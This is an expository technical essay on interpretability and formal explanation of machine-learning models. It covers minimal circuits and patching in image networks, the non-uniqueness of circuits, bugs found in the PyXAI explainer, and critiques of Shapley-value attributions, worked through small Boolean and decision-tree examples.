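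Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the six-component network with zero-patching, the algorithm would classify each of v1 to v5 as a blocking set by itself, because removing any of them from the full network changes the output. It would then return all five and conclude that no smaller circuit exists, even though {v1} alone is faithful.

Hadad and colleagues tried the algorithm on 50 images of handwritten digits, testing blocking sets of up to three components. This took thousands of queries per image, split among 14 parallel processes. The circuits that deletion found were never smaller than the bound and sometimes matched it. This agreement is weak evidence of minimality, because deletion also matches the algorithm's bound in the six-component network, where both miss {v1}.

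### Experiments on image networks

The main experiments used four networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The fourth (TaxiNet) computes a control value for taxiing aircraft from images of a runway. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the other three. In each run, Hadad and colleagues looked for a circuit that worked for three images. They used deletion, and tested the circuit either by running it on the three images or by proving that it worked for every image within a small distance of them. They set the removed components to 0.

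| Network (components) | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (34) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (48) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Photographs (72) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Taxiing (8) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the verified circuits were robust because the method removes a component only after proving that the smaller circuit still works. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. For the digits, four out of five failed for some image whose pixels differed by at most 0.01 from an original. Verification took about 2,000 times as long but added only three neurons on average. However, the sampled method checked only the three original images, and testing many nearby images might have prevented some of these failures in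 much less time than verification.

The results depend heavily on the distance and on the definition of faithfulness. At a distance of 0.05, none of the sampled digit circuits were robust, and the verified ones needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons to be provably robust. In the table, a circuit passes if its score for the correct class is within a tolerance of the full network's score, which does not guarantee that this class still scores highest. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, the sampled digit circuits had only 5.2 neurons and 73% were robust, while the verified ones had 12.0 neurons.

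In the next experiment, Hadad and colleagues found circuits either by using zeros or averages as replacement values or by proof. They then checked whether each circuit still worked with all the activations that images near the original would produce.

| Network | Zeros: size | Zeros: robust | Averages: size | Averages: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
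| Traffic signs | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| Photographs | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| Taxiing | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The robustness figures exclude circuits that the verifier could not decide in time, which made up 31% of the circuits for the photographs. The verified circuits for the photographs contained 91% of the filters, compared with 27% in the first experiment. This experiment allowed the score to differ by only 0.1, while the first allowed a difference of 2.0.

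For the digits, the verified circuits were smaller than the others. A likely reason is that activations from a nearly identical image are close to the original values, so patching them in disturbs the network less than zeros do. But a neuron that is essential for recognising a 7 may barely change among slightly altered images of the same 7, so the method can remove it. If the replacement values equalled the original ones, even an empty circuit would be faithful. Hadad and colleagues once got an empty circuit in the minimality experiment and excluded it from the results. A patching-robust circuit over a small neighbourhood therefore contains the components whose variation matters there, but it may omit some that the prediction depends on.

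### Many circuits for one behaviour

The problem posed by the five minimal circuits in the artificial six-component network also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, and then tried every possible circuit. They found that 85 circuits computed the function perfectly when all other components were removed. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

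They also worked in the other direction, starting with a possible algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under interventions. Both algorithms they tested matched the network perfectly. In total there were 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons, so even intervention experiments did not determine which algorithm the network used.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the same network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

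These counts overstate the problem for minimal sets. Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits from the same count with unnecessary neurons added. That is true of 11 of the 16 faithful circuits in the six-component network. Requiring minimality could still leave more than one circuit, and choosing the smallest is not a good way to pick one. Méloux and colleagues ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node. In the six-component network, {v1} is the smallest circuit, yet v2 and v4 affect the output just as much as v1 does.

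One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. If an engineer can use a circuit to predict what the network will do and how to change it, they may not care that another circuit would work too. This reply is reasonable if the claim is only that the circuit is sufficient, since several circuits can be. But non-uniqueness does refute the claim that a minimal circuit is the only mechanism, or that components outside it play no part.

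Language models have the same problem. Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that one behaviour can yield several distinct circuits, depending on how the researcher does the analysis. They call this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

### Backup components and impossible activations

A network may contain a backup component that becomes active only when another component fails. Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and computes

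a = x

b = x and not a

y = a or b

In the intact network, b is 0 on every input and a alone produces the output. As with Suzy and Billy, setting a to 0 when x is 1 activates b, which keeps the output the same, so a wrongly appears not to matter unless the experiment also holds b at 0. With zero-patching, {a} and {b} are both subset-minimal circuits, so a solver could report {b} even though b is never active in the intact network.

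Patching-robustness can also exclude the backup. In the intact network a can be 0 or 1, so a circuit that keeps only b must give the right output with either value of a. It fails when x is 0 and a is patched to 1, because the output is then 1 instead of 0. {a} passes because b is always 0 in the intact network. The test excludes the backup only if the patches come from both inputs. If they all come from x = 1, and the circuit only has to work on that input, a is always replaced with 1 and even the empty circuit passes.

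Critics also object that patching puts a network into states that it never reaches by itself. A neuron may never output 0 on a real input, so patching it to 0 could be weak evidence about its normal role. Hadad and colleagues avoid this for individual neurons by using only activations that some allowed input produces. However, the circuit still runs on one input while the patches come from another, and the resulting combination of activations may be impossible.

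Whether this matters depends on the claim. Setting v2 to 1 and v3 to 0 in the six-component network is a valid way to show that the output depends on both, even though no input produces that combination, but concluding that the network ever uses this difference would be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a method that looks for variables in a network's activations. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that its interventions may activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow people to predict and control the network.

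### Hardness and scale

Finding circuits is difficult because there are so many candidates and each check can be slow. A network with 72 components has more than 10²¹ possible circuits. Federico Adolfi and colleagues, who study the computational complexity of circuit discovery, proposed quasi-minimal circuits partly for this reason. A binary search can find one, and the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of components, so 34 neurons need at most six checks. Deletion needs 34, and repeating it until every remaining component is essential can take several hundred. But quasi-minimality is a much weaker guarantee, since {v1, v6} satisfies it despite containing a component that always outputs 0.

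Each check is a verification problem, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the verifier in these experiments usually finished within its limit of 45 seconds per query, but the networks were small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest, for traffic signs, has about 273,000, judging by its layer sizes. A language model with a billion parameters is small by current standards, but it has more than 3,600 times as many as the traffic-sign network.

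Treating whole attention heads as components would keep the number of switches manageable in such a model, but the verifier would still have to account for everything the heads compute. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, which most language models use, remain a major challenge. An analyst would also first have to decide which prompts a circuit's guarantee should cover. Small changes to an image's pixels give a natural neighbourhood of similar images, but replacing one word in a prompt can reverse its meaning.

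## Testing a causal claim drawn from a minimal set

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) explains a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. If x1 is 1, the tree outputs the value of x3. If x1 is 0, it outputs 1 when x2 or x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0,0,1,1) the output is 1, and {1,4} is an abductive explanation. Suppose a solver returns this set and an analyst wants to claim that x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 caused the output.

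### Five checks

A completion of a set is an input that keeps the set's actual values and can have any values for the other features. The table shows five checks of {1,4}, in the order an analyst would normally make them.

| Check | Result for {1,4} | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original model on the solver's counterexamples and on random completions | (1,0,0,1) and (0,0,1,0) give 0, and all four completions give 1 | the model's output differs from the one the constraints predict |
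| Try to drop each member | (1,0,0,1) shows that x1 is needed, and (0,0,1,0) shows that x4 is | no counterexample exists without some member |
| Look for other minimal sets | {3,4} is also an abductive explanation | a feature outside the reported set belongs to another one |
| Recompute over another input domain | if x3 must be 1 whenever x1 is 1, the only explanation is {4} | members enter or leave the set |
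| Change each member alone | changing x4 gives output 0, but changing x1 still gives 1 | the output stays the same |

The counterexamples require no extra computation, because the solver found them while extracting the set. Random completions can reveal other errors. If a fraction p of all completions give a different output, the chance that a random sample of n completions includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 1,000, that chance is about 5% when p = 0.3%, and 99.9% when only one completion in a million is an exception. Random runs can therefore expose a badly wrong encoding, but only a proof rules out rare exceptions.

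{1,4} passes the first two checks, so it is a correct abductive explanation. The other three checks limit what the analyst can conclude from it. The explanation depends partly on the rule in the fourth row, which plays the same role as the rule x1 = x3 discussed earlier. Someone who could break the fourth-row rule by setting x1 to 1 and x3 to 0 would get the output 0 even with x4 = 1. The last check refutes the claim that x1 = 0 caused the output by itself, because changing x1 alters the output only if x3 changes too.

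### Relevance and necessity

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The tree's decision has the abductive explanations {1,4} and {3,4} and the contrastive explanations {4} and {1,3}. Feature 4 is therefore necessary, features 1 and 3 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant. When the structural model has no intermediate steps, the relevant features are those that are part of an actual cause, and the necessary features are the but-for causes.

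A reader who saw only {1,4} could not tell that x4 is decisive by itself and x1 is not. The reader also could not distinguish x3 from x2, since neither is in the set, even though x3 = 1 keeps the output at 1 when x1 changes and x2 = 0 does not.

Necessity is easy to check with the but-for test, which takes one run of the model for a yes-or-no feature. *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Silva, 2024) also uses this test.

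Relevance is harder to test. Finding one minimal set that contains a feature proves the feature relevant, but the deletion method may not find such a set, even if it tests that feature last. For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), the order 2, 3, 1 returns {3}, although x1 belongs to the minimal set {1,2}. Proving a feature irrelevant requires showing that no minimal set contains it. Listing every minimal set may take too long. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports that its method succeeded on every decision tree but had difficulty listing all explanations for random forests. A feature missing from an unfinished list may still be relevant. Marques-Silva describes a more direct approach for random forests, which uses a SAT solver to check a single feature and refines the query until the answer is certain. This is orders of magnitude faster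 than encoding the problem as a single formula with "for all" and "there exists".

### Wrong explanations from a formal explainer

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues developed PyXAI, a software library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Their paper, *PyXAI*, states that the library works from the model itself, which ensures that its explanations are faithful. This holds only if the library translates the model correctly.

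In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva compared the library's answers with the logical definitions. They found that some abductive explanations were not sufficient and others were sufficient but not minimal. Some contrastive explanations were wrong, and some were larger than necessary.

In their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers accept that one problem was a bug, which they have fixed. PyXAI did not apply its tie-break rule properly when the trees in a random forest split evenly between two classes. Suppose a forest of four trees answers "no" after a tie, but the encoding answers "yes". Any features that secure two "yes" votes then look sufficient, although the forest needs three. The developers say that insufficient sets "do not look so frequent in practice" and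 would probably be rarer in larger forests.

They attribute most of the other discrepancies, which they call numerous, to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medication for anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only abductive explanation in terms of feature values is "age = 25". PyXAI instead uses the model's own conditions and finds two explanations, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The study's test counts the second as an error because the patient's age alone guarantees approval.

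This is a fair defence, and it shows that relevance depends on the choice of soft constraints. Vaccination is irrelevant if the soft constraints are exact values but relevant if they are conditions. Both verdicts are correct, because the patient's vaccination status makes no difference at 25 but would decide the outcome at 35. Anyone who reports a feature as irrelevant should therefore say whether the sets consist of values or conditions.

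PyXAI also attributes some wrong contrastive explanations to a missing "domain theory", the hard constraints that link its conditions. Without these constraints, a solver can make "over 30" true and "over 5" false for the same patient. A contrastive explanation based on this combination describes no possible input, so an analyst would discover the error by trying to run the model on it.

PyXAI's *Release Notes* describe a separate fault in how versions before 2.0.0 handled XGBoost's base score, the starting value to which a boosted-tree model adds its trees' outputs. Newer versions of XGBoost store this score differently, which led PyXAI to give incorrect predictions and explanations. For a two-class model, a base score of 0.3 contributes ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and the model predicts "yes" if the total is positive. If the trees add 1.0 for some input, the total is 0.15 and the model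 predicts "yes". An encoding that left out the base score would also predict "yes", but it would accept any set of features that keeps the trees' sum above 0, even though the model predicts "yes" only if that sum is above 0.85. Checking only that the encoding and the model agree on the original input would miss this error.

Even a flawless proof about the constraints may not apply to the model. Researchers have begun to certify logic-based explainers, but a certificate for the solver's reasoning does not show that the constraints describe the model in use. An analyst can only establish that by comparing the constraints with the model.

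### A Shapley value for an irrelevant feature

SHAP gives each feature a score instead of selecting a set. Its scores approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure how much each player contributes to a joint result. For a classifier, let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that match the original on the features in S. Fixing feature i as well changes this average by

φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S).

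The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders of fixing the features one at a time.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, applies this to a classifier with four yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs 1 for (0,1,1,1), for (1,0,1,0) and for the four inputs with x1 = x2 = 1, and 0 for the other ten. At (0,0,1,1) the output is 0. By the truth table, the abductive explanations are {1,2} and {2,4}, and the contrastive ones are {2} and {1,4}. Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant and feature 4 is relevant. The accompanying table shows the calculation of Shapley values for these two features, with all 16 inputs equally likely.

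| Features already fixed | Weight | Change from fixing x3 | Change from fixing x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/12 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| 2 | 1/12 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| only the other of 3 and 4 | 1/12 | +1/8 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and the other of 3 and 4 | 1/12 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 2 and the other of 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/4 |
| all three others | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | | **1/12** | **0** |

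Feature x4 is part of an actual cause, but it scores 0 because the changes from fixing it cancel out, while an irrelevant feature scores 0.083. Features 1 and 2 score −0.125 and −0.333.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, and warns that people may look at "the wrong causes of predictions". Marques-Silva's 2026 talk gives counts for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger score in absolute value than a relevant one for at least one input. This happens in about 105,000 of the roughly one million pairs of a function and an input, or 10%. An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all in only 0.2%. These counts give every function equal weight, so they do not show how often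 the problem affects trained models.

### Do Shapley values answer a different question?

Shapley values measure how each feature value shifts the average output, so a defender can reply that they were never meant to identify members of minimal sets. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate a version of this reply, arguing that an irrelevant feature should have no importance because its value is "absolutely unimportant" for keeping or changing the prediction. They also prove that a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some minimal adversarial example, where "minimal" means that no smaller set of changes would alter the output.

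Calling x3 "absolutely unimportant" in the four-feature classifier is too strong. Changing x2 to 1 at (0,0,1,1) changes the output to 1, but only while x3 and x4 are both 1, since (0,1,0,1) still gives 0. Guaranteeing the change therefore requires keeping x3 at 1, so x3 belongs to the support of a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. Its positive Shapley value reflects a real tendency of x3 = 1 to favour the output 1 when other features vary.

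But the size of this tendency depends on how often the other features take each value. If x1 and x2 were 0 in every case in the population, the average output would be 0 whichever features were fixed, and all four scores would be 0, even though the classifier and its minimal sets over all inputs would be the same. Correlation can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses. For the model that outputs x3, if x1 and x3 are always equal and are 1 in half of the cases, both get a score of 1/4 at (1,0,1).

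The defence helps less with an example by the PhD student O. Letoffe, also from the 2026 talk. In one version, the model outputs 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 2 when x2 = 1 and −2 when x2 = 0. At (1,1), changing x1 changes the output from 1 to 2, while changing x2 does nothing, so {1} is the only explanation of either kind. The average output is 0.5 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.5 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 scores 0.5. The scores describe averages correctly, but anyone who used them to decide which input to change would choose the wrong one.

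The defence also applies only to exact Shapley values. SHAP estimates them from samples, and Marques-Silva cites experiments in which these estimates had little or no correlation with the exact values.

### Scores built from minimal sets

Researchers can instead calculate an attribution score from the minimal sets. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) scores a feature by the share of a decision's abductive explanations that contain it. Another approach keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with a function based on sufficiency. In its simplest form, this function is 1 if fixing a set of features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders of the features in which fixing that feature is the step that guarantees the output. Researchers have measured voters' power this way since the 1950s. The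 table compares the scores for the four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1).

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Share of abductive explanations | Shapley value based on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | −0.333 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Sufficiency-based Shapley values and Halpern and Chockler's degree of responsibility are both 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant, but they can disagree about the relevant features. For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), the abductive explanations are {3} and {1,2}, so each feature belongs to half of them. The Shapley values are 2/3 for x3 and 1/6 for each of the others, while the degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three. The minimal sets determine which features are relevant, but ranking those features also requires choosing what to count.

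These scores can be hard to compute. Yu and colleagues prove that computing the share is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. It remains #P-hard even when every contrastive explanation is given and each has only two members. Their algorithm therefore estimates the share and improves the estimate as it runs. It first searches for contrastive explanations, which also turns up a varied collection of abductive ones, and switches to searching for abductive explanations directly when new ones become rare.

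### Tests with a known answer

Researchers have also used formal definitions to check heuristic explanations. Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that the feature sets from model-agnostic methods are insufficient "in the vast majority of cases". In the experiments with mined rules described earlier, most explanations from Anchor, LIME and SHAP for decision lists also failed to meet the logical definition when the rules were not used. This result is more damaging for Anchor, which looks for sufficient sets, than for LIME and SHAP, which only score features.

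Such comparisons take the formal explanation as the correct answer, so they cannot test the formal method. Testing it requires a model whose mechanism is known beforehand. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values* (2025) comes close by testing explanation tools on random Boolean formulae. Its own tool, B-ReX, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.072, where 0 means identical distributions. But B-ReX is a black-box tool, so its score is not evidence about sets that a solver extracts from a model's constraints.

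Jose and Majumdar's experiments, described earlier, test constraint-based methods more directly because the programs contained known bugs. Their tool nearly always reported the faulty line, but usually along with correct lines, so it narrowed the search without identifying the cause.

An analyst could test the method on a trained model by planting a shortcut in the training photographs, such as the snow in the earlier wolf example. The model might not learn to use the snow, so the analyst would first have to edit the background and confirm that the output changes. If the model relied only on snow, an exact solver with a correct encoding must return {snow} over all combinations of snow and build, and any other answer would indicate a bug. The analyst should also run the test over only those inputs that resemble the training photographs. There, {wolf's build} is also a correct answer, so a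 method that passes the first test can still fail to reveal the shortcut.
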